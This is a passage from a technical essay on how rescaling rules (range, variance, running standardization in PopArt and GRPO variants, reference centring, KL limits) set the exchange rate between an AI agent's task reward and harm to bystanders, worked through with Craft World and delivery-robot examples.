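The range rule is the zero-one rule that Hausman discussed, applied to whatever list of outcomes the designer picks. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) used the name "relative utilitarianism" for rescaling everyone's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them up. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the low-impact proposal with the scaling factor μ, prefers the mean-to-maximum rule on intuitive grounds. In the blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he explains that a random policy would achieve the mean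 and the best policy would achieve the maximum. An agent with a single goal has the job of getting from the mean to the maximum, and he sees no clear reason why the worst possible outcome should matter. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) argue for using the variance in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

In Craft World, the first agent can leave with the key, return it or let the second agent go first. These choices gave returns of −24, −25 and −33 for the first agent and −123, −33 and −25 for the second. The range is 9 for the first agent and 98 for the second, so the range rule multiplies both switching weights by 98/9, raising them from 1/90 and 1 to 0.12 and 10.9. The other two rules give nearly the same numbers, and under all three the agent returns the key at a normalized weight of 1.

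### One more policy on the list

Now suppose someone points out that the first agent could also wreck the factory on its way. This would leave it with −30 and the second agent with −1,000. Both would be better off if the first agent simply left with the key, so nobody would choose the new policy at any weight. But it is possible, and adding it to the list changes the switching weights:

| Measure of spread | Three policies | With the fourth policy |
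|---|---|---|
| range | 0.12 and 10.9 | 1.20 and 108 |
| mean to maximum | 0.12 and 10.6 | 0.75 and 67.6 |
| standard deviation | 0.12 and 11.0 | 1.24 and 111 |

With the range or variance rule and a weight of 1, the first agent now keeps the key. By returning it, the first agent would lose 1 of the 9 points in its range, or 11%. The second agent would gain 90 points, which used to be 92% of its range of 98 but is only 9% of its new range of 975. The mean-to-maximum rule still has the first agent return the key, because one very bad outcome among four lowers the mean by only a quarter of its size. If the fourth policy left the second agent with −1,400, that rule would fail too.

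A manufacturer that wanted its robot to be inconsiderate could therefore add disasters to the list of possible outcomes instead of lowering the weight on other people's welfare, and no one could tell from the published weight.

Some dependence on the list is unavoidable. Arrow required that a ranking of two options use only people's utilities for those two, a condition known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Dhillon and Mertens argue that comparing how strongly people prefer things has to violate this condition. If preferences are the only evidence that the gardener cares more than the cyclist about a choice between two routes, that evidence must come from how each of them ranks the routes against other things. Dhillon and Mertens's axioms keep most of Arrow's framework but let the ranking depend on how intense preferences are, and relative utilitarianism is the only rule that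 satisfies them.

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) consider rankings that obey expected utility theory, follow unanimous preferences and stay the same when two people swap preferences. They show that no such ranking can both ignore preferences about unavailable options and stay unaffected when an option becomes unavailable. Relaxing the first condition leads to range normalization over all possible options. Slightly relaxing the second leads to range normalization over the available options. The relaxed second condition lets an option affect the ranking of the others only if it is better or worse for someone than all of them, as wrecking the factory is. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives the same rule for people negotiating an agreement, from two axioms about randomizing and standard axioms of bargaining theory.

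The other two rules are sensitive to more kinds of change. Adding a policy that gave the two agents −30 and −100 would not change the range rule's exchange rate, because both values lie within the existing ranges, but it would raise the upper switching weight under the variance rule from 11.0 to 11.5. Duplicate policies also affect that weight, which would rise to 14.6 if the first agent could leave with the key by 100 equivalent paths and each counted as a separate policy.

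Armstrong considers another defect more serious. Suppose half of a robot's deliveries take it past the gardener, where it either crosses her flowers or takes a detour of 4 steps. The other half take it past an empty lot, where it chooses between two routes that also differ by 4 steps. If all four policies count equally, the variance rule gives an exchange rate of 0.57. Now suppose the robot notices, before it chooses, whether the gardener's gate is red or green. Nobody cares about the colour, but the robot now has eight policies instead of four, and the exchange rate becomes 0.69. The range rule gives 0.8 in both cases. Mainly because of such examples, Armstrong concludes that the range rule, which he calls simplistic, has the best formal properties.

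A commenter on his post suggests measuring spread only over policies that some party likes best. In Craft World these are leaving with the key and letting the other agent go first, so the fourth policy drops out and the exchange rate returns to 9/98. But the calculation then includes extravagant wishes. Suppose the gardener's favourite policy is for the robot to spend the day weeding her beds, which takes it 500 steps and gives her 1 point more than intact flowers alone. Measured over that policy and the robot's own favourite, the task's range is 494 and hers is 11. A detour of 4 steps is then under 1% of the task's range, and the robot takes it at any weight above 0.009, even though her flowers matter no more to her than before.

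### A splash and a death

The rules work worst when there are only two options. Suppose a robot can take a direct route or a detour of 4 steps. On Monday, the direct route would splash a pedestrian's shoes, a loss of 0.1 points to her. On Tuesday, it would push her in front of a bus, a loss of 1,000 points. If the robot rescales for each decision, her range and the task's both count as 1 on both days. With a weight of 0.9 on her welfare, the robot takes the direct route both times and kills her on Tuesday. With a weight of 1.1, it takes the detour both times. No weight makes it take the direct route on Monday and the detour on Tuesday.

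This holds for all three rules because, with two options, rescaling preserves only which option each party prefers. If one option gives a higher task reward and the other is better for one bystander, the agent always chooses the option favored by the higher weight.

With more people and only two possible outcomes, the rule amounts to a majority vote. Peitler and Schlag take an example from Pearce in which four children get 1,001 toys each under plan X and 1,000 under plan Y. A fifth child has a fatal illness, which Y would cure. If X and Y are the only outcomes on the list, X wins by 4 to 1 and the fifth child dies. Peitler and Schlag then add outcomes in which one of the other four dies instead. For each of those four, one toy is now a tiny fraction of the range between that child's best and worst outcomes, so Y's score rises to almost 5 while X's stays at 4.

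Votes can also go round in circles. MacAskill and colleagues prove this for every rule that rescales separately for each decision, using three parties with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Give the first weight to a delivery and the others to the gardener and the cyclist:

| | Delivery | Gardener | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| weight | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| route A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| route B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
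| route C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only A and B are open, B is better for the delivery and the cyclist, and it wins by 0.7 to 0.3. If only B and C are open, C wins by 0.7 to 0.3, and if only C and A are open, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. When all three are open, the range rule scores A at 0.45, B at 0.5 and C at 0.55, so the robot takes C. If roadworks then close B, the robot switches from C to A, even though it wasn't going to use B.

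### Normalizing over every possible decision

The natural reply is to measure each party's spread once, over everything that could ever happen. A splash would then cover a small part of the pedestrian's range, and death would cover a large part. MacAskill and colleagues favour a version of this, mainly because it lets some decisions matter more to a party than other decisions do.

The limits of what could happen sometimes seem clear, as in Peitler and Schlag's example of a firm that can charge students $20 and adults $35, or everyone $30. Economists often compare such policies by consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay beyond the price. Moving from separate prices to a single price lowers the students' total surplus from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so the single price gives the larger sum. Now suppose each group's surplus is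 rescaled so that buying nothing scores 0 and getting the product at its production cost, which is zero in this example, scores 1. The same move then lowers the students' score from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' only from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are equally large, separate prices rank higher under this range rule.

A robot's bystanders have no such obvious limits. If there is always a better outcome, the range is infinite and the rule can't be applied. If the designer sets limits, she is choosing the unit. Any revision of those limits would also be open to the same objection as in Hausman's example, where flowers count for half as much for a reader once a novel has widened her imagination.

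A probability distribution over decisions can keep the spread finite. MacAskill and colleagues would take the expected range or variance over all the sets of options the agent might face, using the probabilities it had before learning anything. They keep these probabilities fixed because updating them would change the exchange rate as the agent learned.

The robot can always choose between a direct route and a detour of 4 steps. In 999 decisions out of 1,000, the direct route splashes a pedestrian, who loses 0.1 points, and in the other it kills her, a loss of 1,000 points. The expected range of her welfare is about 1.1 points and the task's is 4, so k is 3.6. This rescaling is far better than treating the two harms alike, because at a weight of 1 the robot would give up about a third of a step to avoid a splash and about 3,600 steps to avoid killing her.

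But if 1 decision in 100 is deadly, her expected range is about 10.1 and the robot gives up only about 400 steps to save her life. The robot therefore does less to protect people each time if its work endangers them more often. If a designer is unsure whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, the possible exchange rates differ by a factor of nine.

MacAskill and colleagues concede that people will often have little idea where an option lies among all possible ones. They don't consider this a decisive objection, because they aim to describe which choices are correct rather than provide a procedure for making them. The objection is more serious for someone designing an AI agent, who does need a procedure.

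### Why equal variance might mean equal say

The main argument for variance normalization was written for a different problem, which is how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. The person deciding assigns each theory a probability, called her *credence*. MacAskill and colleagues want theories with the same credence to have the same influence on what she does, or *equal say*. The credences serve as weights, and the argument can also be applied to people.

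They begin with cases in which the older rules seem unfair. In one, Sophie has a credence of 1% in a theory that treats lying as absolutely wrong and 99% in a theory that counts lives, with a best outcome of ten billion happy lives and a worst of ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Under the range rule, a lie is as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the second, so she has to tell the truth. She would still have to if her credence in the first theory were only 0.000001%.

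The same imbalance can arise between bystanders. Suppose there are 100 options. The cyclist cares only whether his path is clear, so he values half of them at 0 and half at 10. The gardener values 98 of them at close to 0, one at −50 and one at 50. Under the range rule, the cyclist's ordinary stake of 10 points counts 100 times as much as the gardener's ordinary stake of 1 point. Under the variance rule it counts about 14 times as much, because the standard deviations are 5 and about 7. The variance rule therefore gives less of an advantage than the range rule does to someone who sees every option as either good or bad.

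MacAskill and colleagues reject the mean-to-maximum rule because it gives different weight to a set of preferences and its mirror image. If most options are good for a party and a few are terrible, the mean lies near the maximum, so the divisor is small and the party's preferences count for more than they would if most options were bad and a few were wonderful. This is why the rule kept protecting the second agent in Craft World after the other two rules had stopped. A designer worried about rare disasters might welcome the difference, but she would have to justify the rule on grounds other than giving each party an equal say.

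Their formal argument treats a party's values as a point in space, with one coordinate per option. A party that values all options equally has no say. A party's say is therefore the distance from its point to the nearest point with equal coordinates. For the first agent in Craft World, that nearest point is −27.3 for every policy, and the distance is

√(3.33² + 2.33² + 5.67²) ≈ 7.0

For the second agent, the distance is 77. This distance equals the standard deviation times the square root of the number of options. The number of options is the same for everyone, so giving all parties the same distance gives them the same variance.

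The premise about distance largely determines what equal say means. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences, equal say means equal average deviation from the median. If it is the largest single difference, equal say means equal range. MacAskill and colleagues admit that ordinary distance isn't obviously correct, and defend it partly because it is mathematically well behaved, since it treats all directions alike. It also gives every option the same importance, which is why duplicates have an influence.

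Another version of the argument defines a party's say in terms of voting power. Suppose we don't know how the total weight will be divided among the parties, and we add a tiny amount for one of them. The chance that this reverses a choice between options A and B is proportional to the difference between A and B for that party. If the choice reverses, the party gains that difference, so its expected gain from the pair is proportional to the square of the difference. Adding up the squares over all pairs gives the party's variance, up to a constant, so parties with equal variance get the same benefit from a little extra weight. If we counted only the chance of reversing the choice, and not the size of the gain, we would equalize the average absolute difference instead.

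Two premises of this argument can be challenged. The first is that the gain must be measured in the rescaled units the rule uses to decide, because there is no other common unit. The argument therefore shows only that the variance rule meets its own standard of fairness, and someone who thinks the gardener really has more at stake can reject that standard. The second is that before anyone knows the weights, every option is equally likely to rank first. In Craft World, wrecking the factory can never rank first, so extra weight can never reverse a choice between it and another policy. Yet pairs that include it make up 99% of the second agent's sum of squares, so the argument counts influence that the agent will never have.

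### When parties can misreport their values

Rescaling removes the simplest way to gain influence. A gardener who multiplies all her reported losses by 100 gains nothing under any of the three rules. She can still misreport the sizes of her losses relative to one another. According to Armstrong, any rule that rescales each party separately will sometimes reward lying. But Cotton-Barratt showed that variance normalization resists such lying when a party doesn't know what the others want.

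The voting-power argument suggests why. If u is a party's true value and r the value it reports, the expected gain from a pair of options is proportional to (r(A) − r(B)) · (u(A) − u(B)). The variance rule fixes the sum of the squared reported differences, so the sum of these products is largest when the reported differences are proportional to the true ones. Honest reporting is therefore best. The range rule only requires reports to lie between 0 and 1, so the best report is 1 for every option the party values above its average and 0 for every option below.

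This relies on the agents not knowing each other's returns. Suppose the weight is 1.2 and the second agent in Craft World knows the first agent's returns. If it is honest, it gets the key back and ends up with −33. It can get −25 by claiming that only going first has any value and that the other two policies are equally bad, because it then goes first. The lie works under both the variance rule and the range rule. People who deal with the same delivery robot every day would learn what it responds to.

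People who lie about their preferences can still reach a stable division of goods. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* studies people who divide goods by the range rule and may report any utility function with diminishing returns. One stable result is roughly what they would get by trading in a market with equal budgets. Under some conditions, all stable results are of this kind if nobody randomizes.

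### Equal say for a parcel

MacAskill and colleagues raise the objection to their own project that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly, so fairness gives no reason to inflate the stakes of a theory on which little is at stake. They answer that giving theories equal say may still be useful where no true comparison exists, or where the true comparison would let one party dominate everything. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories actually compare.

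The objection is stronger when one party is a task, because giving a parcel less influence than a gardener does not wrong the parcel. Peitler and Schlag's axioms also lose their appeal, because the requirement that swapping two people's preferences changes nothing is a way of being impartial between people. The claim that no true comparison exists is only partly right, because the customer can say how much a step of delay matters to her. Rescaling discards that information.

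Under the range rule, the tradeoff depends on which failures the designer lists. Suppose a delivery is worth 20 points, minus one for each step, and the robot can cross the flowers in 6 steps, go around them in 10, or stay at the depot for 0 points. The task's range is 14 and the gardener's is 10, so the robot goes around if the weight on the gardener's welfare is above 4/14, or 0.29. If the designer leaves the depot off the list, the threshold rises to 1. If she keeps it but makes the delivery worth 200 points, the threshold falls to 0.02. Raising the delivery's value therefore makes the robot go around at much lower weights, even though the detour delays the customer by the same amount as before.

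Measuring spread over all possible decisions makes the mismatch worse. Suppose the robot's routes never differ by more than 20 steps, while the gardener's life could go better or worse by 2,000 points. The detour's 4 steps are then 0.2 of the task's range (4/20), and the flowers' 10 points are 0.005 of hers (10/2,000). The robot crosses the flowers unless the weight on her welfare is above 40, because the rescaling treats the full range of parcel arrival times as equal to the full range of what could happen to her.

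Equal say makes more sense between the gardener and the customer, because it compares two lives. If the customer loses 0.2 points of welfare per step and her life could also vary by 2,000 points, the detour lowers her welfare by 0.8 points, or 0.0004 of her range. The threshold is then 0.08. This still assumes that the range of possible welfare over a whole life is the same size for everyone.

### Sequences of choices that everyone ranks lower

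In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) found a problem that arises even if each choice looks fair on its own. Someone has a credence of 1/2 in each of two moral theories, and will soon read an argument that raises one credence to 1/2 + ε and lowers the other to 1/2 − ε, where ε is less than 1/4. She will then choose between *up* and *down*. Down is worth 4 on both theories. Up is worth 5 on the theory that the argument supported and 1 on the other.

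With two options, range and variance normalization both follow the theory with more credence, so she goes up whichever theory gains. Now look at this plan from the beginning, assuming that one of the theories is true. The argument will support that theory with a probability of 1/2 + ε, so the plan's expected value is

(1/2 + ε) · 5 + (1/2 − ε) · 1 = 3 + 4ε

which is less than 4. This holds for both theories, so each of them ranks always going down above the plan that she follows. Gustafsson also gives a longer version in which the stakes don't depend on which theory the argument supports.

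His case depends on shifting credences, but a calculation with Craft World shows that the problem can also arise with fixed weights, which designers usually use. The agents play two episodes, with a normalized weight of 1 and the range rule applied to each episode separately. In one episode, the first agent could wreck the factory, for returns of −30 for itself and −1,000 for the second agent. This widens the second agent's range, so the second agent's losses count for less, and the first agent keeps the key. In the other episode, the first agent could instead get hopelessly lost, for returns of −1,000 for itself and −60 for the second agent. This widens its own range to 976, so the 8 points it loses by waiting hardly count, and it lets the second agent go first.

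| | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| choices under the range rule | −57 | −148 |
| returning the key both times | −50 | −66 |

Both agents would have been better off if the first had returned the key in both episodes. The loss came entirely from the two extra policies, even though no one chose them. They made the exchange rate 0.009 in one episode and 10 in the other, so the first agent took 90 points from the second to save 1 of its own, and then gave up 8 to give the second agent 8.

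Gustafsson considers several solutions. Rescaling over all possible options fails for theories with no best or worst option. A fixed prior over options would keep the spread finite, but he finds it implausible that the right choice now should depend on probabilities someone held in the past. Following Pivato, he also calls the prior ad hoc, and points out that adding a duplicate option can still change the variance. A person could instead choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it, but she would then have to ignore anything she later learned about morality. Or she could rescale over all the plans that were available at the start, but her choice would then depend on options she can no longer reach, and he sees no reason to give the starting moment this special role.

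These objections are weaker for a machine, because its designer has to fix its objective at some point anyway and it isn't supposed to revise its moral views while in use. The duplicates are still a problem, and so is choosing which decisions to include.

Gustafsson ends up with some sympathy for exchange rates that nobody can justify. An agent that always maximizes the weighted sum at a fixed rate can't follow a plan that every party ranks below another available plan, because the other plan would have a higher weighted sum. With the rate fixed at 9/98, the value from the original three policies, the first agent returns the key in both episodes.

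## Rescaling rewards with running statistics during training

Normalizing by the spread of possible outcomes requires a list of those outcomes, which doesn't exist for a language model that can write any text or for a robot in a town it hasn't seen yet. Training systems can instead estimate the spread from the rewards the agent has collected so far. *Standardizing* a reward means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. When a system standardizes task reward and harm separately, it sets an exchange rate between them that changes as the agent learns.

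### PopArt

Van Hasselt and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, PopArt ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets"), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016). The targets are the returns that a neural network learns to predict, which may be around 1 in one game and in the tens of thousands in another. PopArt keeps a running mean μ and a running scale σ of these returns, trains the network to predict the standardized return g, and converts its prediction back to the original scale as σg + μ.

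Updating μ and σ would change every prediction, so PopArt adjusts the network's last layer to compensate. Suppose μ is 50, σ is 10 and the network's output is 0.5, which stands for a return of 55. If new data move μ to 40 and σ to 20, the same output would stand for 50. PopArt changes the last layer so that the output becomes 0.75 and the prediction stays at 55. With a single reward, this makes learning easier without changing which action looks best.

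Later versions train one agent on many games and keep separate statistics for each game. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say the purpose is to make the agent care equally about all tasks. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), each update moves the statistics 0.03% of the way towards the new data, and the scale must stay between 0.0001 and a million. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) uses 0.1% and limits of 0.001 and 1,000.

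An agent like this plays one game at a time, so it never has to give up points in one game to gain points in another. A delivery robot does have to trade its task reward against the gardener's welfare, because the same step affects both the parcel and the gardener. Rescaling the two rewards separately can therefore change which step is best.

### Adding first or standardizing first

GRPO, a training method for language models, has the model answer the same prompt several times and standardizes each answer's reward using the statistics of that group. This standardized reward is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

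With several rewards, GRPO normally adds them up and standardizes the total, which we can call joint standardization. *MO-GRPO* and *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead standardize each reward separately and then add them. *GDPO* also standardizes the sum over the whole batch of prompts so that using more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Suppose an agent attempts a job four times. Success is worth 10 points, two of the attempts do 1 point of harm, and harm has a weight of 1.

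| Attempt | Task reward | Harm | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmless success | 10 | 0 | 1.09 | 2 |
| harmless failure | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
| harmful success | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| harmful failure | 0 | 1 | −1.09 | −2 |

Under joint standardization, the totals are 10, 0, 9 and −1, and the harmful success gets almost as much encouragement as the harmless one. Under separate standardization, the task rewards become 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the harms become −1, −1, 1 and 1. Subtracting the harms from the task rewards gives the last column, where a harmful success has the same total as a harmless failure.

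The last column would be the same if each harm were 0.001 instead of 1. The standard deviation is 5 for task reward and 0.5 for harm, so standardizing them separately sets the exchange rate at 10 units of task reward per unit of harm. With harms of 0.001, the rate becomes 10,000. This is the variance rule applied to what the agent happened to do instead of everything it could do. The argument that equal variance gives each party an equal say doesn't show that a minor harm should count as much as a serious one.

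Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, let the designer limit how often the agent may break each rule. Training then sets the weights, raising a rule's weight while violations exceed the limit and lowering it when they don't. Girgis and colleagues argue for separate standardization because it preserves these learned weights. They show that joint standardization multiplies each weight by that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. In the example, the weight on harm falls from 1 to about 0.1, while the weight on task reward stays at almost 1. But these weights apply to standardized rewards. In the original points, joint standardization keeps the ratio at 1 to 1, while separate standardization changes it to 10 to 1. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective. Joint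 standardization is therefore right if the designer already has a good exchange rate, but otherwise the ratio it preserves is meaningless.

The two methods also treat ties differently. Liu and colleagues object that joint standardization erases differences, since if one of two answers has a total of 0, the advantages are the same whether the other has 1 or 2. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that separate standardization can give unequal advantages to answers with equal totals, and counts this as useful extra information. But if the exchange rate is correct, answers with equal totals should get equal advantages. Suppose three attempts earn 10, 9 and 0 points for the task and do 1, 0 and 0 points of harm. Their totals are 9, 9 and 0, but their separately standardized advantages are −0.60, 1.30 and −0.70, so training would discourage the first attempt even though its total ties for the highest.

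### Results with language models

The case for standardizing rewards separately is strongest when their scales are accidental. *MO-GRPO* reports an experiment in which models learned to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more, so they dominated the total. In one example, a model trained with joint standardization stopped writing Japanese and returned simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred that model's translations to those of its untrained version in 35.6% of comparisons. For the model trained with separate standardization, the figure was 68.8%.

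Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, with rewards for correctness and format. Over five runs, switching from joint to separate standardization raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. Without division by the standard deviation, no answers had the correct format. In *Two is better than one* (2026), accuracy stayed near its peak with separate standardization but peaked early and then declined with joint standardization.

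Other results are less favourable. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on code generation, using seven rewards and models of four sizes. Average pass rates differed by less than 0.2 percentage points at the three smaller sizes, and separate standardization scored 1.6 points higher at the largest. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists four training runs that used variants of separate standardization. None beat the existing method, but one crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory, so these runs are weak evidence against the idea.

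Hu and colleagues' own method outperformed both on average at every size. It adds the rewards in their original units, subtracts the mean total, and divides by a number that depends only on how the rewards correlate. This changes the size of the updates but keeps the stated exchange rate. In the four-attempt example, a harmful success would still get 82% as much encouragement as a harmless one, as under joint standardization.

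Their experiment on agent security is closer to the problem of bystanders. An agent earned 1 point for finishing a user's task and 1 point for resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data it read. Before training, a model with 7 billion parameters finished 65% of tasks when there was no attack, on a benchmark not used in training. It finished 30% after training with joint standardization and 60% after training with their method. The two methods used the same rewards and weights and differed only in how strongly each prompt's results changed the model. Rescaling can therefore affect how useful an agent remains even when the exchange rate is fixed.

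### An exchange rate that drifts

Separate standardization also causes a problem when the agent learns to be careful. If an attempt does 1 point of harm with probability p, the standard deviation of harm is √(p(1 − p)), which shrinks as harm becomes rare. The table shows the resulting exchange rate, in points of task reward per point of harm, when success is worth 10 points and harm is unrelated to success.

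| Attempts that do harm | Agent succeeds half the time | Agent succeeds 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2 |
| 10% | 17 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 50 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 500 | 100 |

At first the agent would give up 10 points of task reward to prevent one point of harm. If it becomes careful before it becomes skilled, it will give up 50 points and later 500. If it becomes skilled first, it will give up only 2. The designer's stated weight is the same in all of these cases.

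She could measure both standard deviations before training and keep them fixed. That would stop the drift, but the exchange rate would depend on how the untrained agent behaved. Each harm would carry less weight for an agent that did harm in half its early attempts than for one that did harm in a tenth of them.

Measurement error also lowers the exchange rate, because it increases the measured spread of harm. If half of all attempts do 1 point of harm, and the detector adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the measured standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.71 and the exchange rate falls from 10 to 7. Separate standardization therefore gives the least weight to people whose welfare is hardest to measure, even if they have as much at stake as everyone else.

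Liu and colleagues found that changing a reward's weight can have little effect on a model's behaviour. They rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems and for keeping its answers under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard test by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They attribute this to length being much easier to learn than mathematics. Drift may have contributed under separate standardization, since only 0.2% of answers on that test were too long at a weight of 1. But the weight had just as little effect under joint standardization, so drift can't be the main cause.

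Rewarding length only when the answer was correct worked better. With separate standardization, accuracy on the test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers rose to 12.3%. Changing the weight also had more predictable effects. *What Broke & Why* likewise recommends counting secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. That condition would backfire for harm to bystanders, because an agent that failed at its task could do any amount of damage without a penalty.

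### Tiny harms and rare disasters

Dividing by a very small standard deviation magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum random variation in GRPO's updates grows in inverse proportion to the variance of the rewards. An agent that almost never does harm might therefore learn from random fluctuations in the harm detector's output.

To guard against this, designers usually add a small constant ε to the divisor. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) does so for rewards that hardly vary within a group. But ε is in the same unit as the reward. With an ε of 0.0005, the harms of 0.001 in the four-attempt example would count half as much as they do without it, while harms of 1 would be almost unaffected. By choosing ε, the designer therefore decides which harms are too small to matter, and multiplying all harm numbers by 1,000 would change which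 harms those are.

Severe harms cause the opposite problem. If exactly one of eight attempts does harm, its standardized harm is √7, or about 2.6, however bad the harm is. Splashing a pedestrian, which takes 0.1 points from her, therefore has the same effect on training as killing her, which takes 1,000. And if a death occurs once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 1,250 contains a death, and the agent learns nothing about deaths from the other groups.

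Rescaling with running statistics over a long history can preserve the difference between the two harms, but a single rare, severe harm can distort the scale for thousands of updates. Suppose a robot splashes someone in half its attempts and has never killed anyone. The standard deviation of harm is 0.05, so a splash is 2 standard deviations worse than no splash. With PopArt's step size of 0.1%, one death raises the standard deviation to about 32, which shrinks that difference to 0.003 standard deviations. Without another death, the standard deviation takes about 11,800 more updates to fall back to 0.1. Until then, splashes count for less than half as much as before the death, so the robot has less reason to avoid small harms.

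### Centring on a reference response

Another approach is to compare each answer with a fixed reference for the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, studied rewards learned from people's comparisons, which lack a natural zero and unit. They replace a learned reward r with

u = ln( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))) )

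where r_ref is the reward of the reference response. In the Bradley-Terry model, the fraction is the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference. Adding the transformed rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness gives the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats both references, provided that people judge the two qualities independently.

Wang and colleagues chose variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers from the model and set the reference at the 85th percentile. Suppose one answer beats each reference 90% of the time, while another beats the helpfulness reference 99% of the time but the harmlessness reference only 45% of the time. The sum of the original rewards is almost the same for both answers. After the transformation, the probability of beating both references is 0.81 for the first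 answer and 0.45 for the second, so training favours the first, more balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. In their experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, the transformed sum worked better than the plain sum at every strength of regularization they tried.

The transformation also limits how much harm an answer can make up for by being helpful. An answer as helpful as the reference scores ln 0.5, or −0.69, and no answer can score above 0. Being more helpful than the reference therefore adds at most 0.69, while the loss for harm has no limit.

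Centring fixes the zero of the scale but not its unit. The unit comes from the curve, so it depends on how consistently people judge, as with the gardener's morning and evening answers. If raters prefer a refusal to a harmful answer 95% of the time, the answer's harmlessness score is ln 0.05, or −3.0. If tired raters prefer the refusal only 60% of the time, the score is ln 0.40, or −0.92, so the same harm receives about a third of the penalty.

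### A penalty as a share of the mean reward

A designer can also decide how large the penalty should be on average. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, needed such a rule because their penalty and their reward came from different models. Their penalty is for uncertainty about how good an answer is, not for harm. The reward measures how much more likely the trained model is to give an answer than the model they started from. They aim for a penalty of 10%, 30% or 50% of the mean reward and track that mean with a moving average. (For the subtracted penalty, the formula in the paper has 1 − z where the description calls for z, so a setting of 30% would literally give 70%.)

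Subtracting a penalty gave mean scores of −0.005, 0.021 and −0.015 on 500 test prompts for the three settings, compared with −0.001 for no penalty. The standard errors were about 0.011, so these differences could be due to chance. Rescaling each reward by a factor that depends on its uncertainty did better, with a score of 0.099 at 30%.

Under this rule, the coefficient on harm would drift even faster than under separate standardization. Suppose the mean task reward is 5 and half of all attempts do 1 point of harm, so the mean harm is 0.5. A penalty of 30% of the mean reward then requires a coefficient of 3. Once only 1% of attempts do harm, the coefficient has to be 150 to keep the same share. Adding 5 points to every task reward would double the coefficient, and if the mean task reward were zero, harm would have no penalty.

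### Limiting each objective's influence

At each update, Abdolmaleki and colleagues' method calculates a separate improved policy for each objective k, using the formula exp(Q/η) from earlier, rather than adding the rewards together. A limit εₖ sets how far that policy may move from the current one, measured by *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. (These limits are unrelated to the ε in the divisor.) The method then fits a single new policy to all the separate ones. Multiplying one objective's rewards by 20 also makes that objective's temperature η 20 times larger, so the result stays the same.

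They tested this with three actions. One was best for the first objective, another was best for the second, and the third was a compromise. An agent that maximized an equally weighted sum of the rewards chose the compromise, but it switched to the first objective's best action when they multiplied that objective's rewards by 20. Their method, with equal limits, kept choosing the compromise. In a harder test, a simulated humanoid had to run fast while using little energy. When they multiplied the energy penalty by 10, agents trained on weighted sums no longer ran well, but some of those trained with limits still did.

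A limit measures influence on behaviour, not how much someone's welfare matters. Suppose the delivery robot is equally likely to cross the flowers or go around them, and the limits are 0.01 for the job and 0.002 for the gardener. The policy for the job can raise the chance of crossing from 50% to 57%, and the policy for the gardener can raise the chance of going around from 50% to 53%. Combining them gives a 52% chance of crossing, whether the gardener would lose 10 points or 10,000.

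We can convert the limits into a caring weight. For small limits, the KL divergence is about σ²/(2η²), where σ is the standard deviation of an objective's expected returns over the available actions. Solving for η and comparing the two objectives gives an effective caring weight of about

(σ₁/σ₂) · √(ε₂/ε₁)

where 1 is the job and 2 is the gardener. The factor σ₁/σ₂ is the same kind of exchange rate as in separate standardization, and it also drifts as the policy changes. The square root takes the place of the moral weight, so the limits in the example correspond to a weight of 0.45 and not 0.2.

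The method distinguishes between small and large harms to some extent, because each objective has a single temperature for all the situations in a batch. If some routes would splash a pedestrian and others would kill her, the deadly ones use up more of the harm objective's limit. But the limit stays the same, so a robot will use all of it on splashes if it never comes near a deadly situation, and less of it if it often does.

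## Measuring both sides in one unit from the start

A designer can pick one unit first and measure both the job and the harm in it, instead of rescaling two sets of numbers afterwards. The main ways of doing this give quite different results in the following case.

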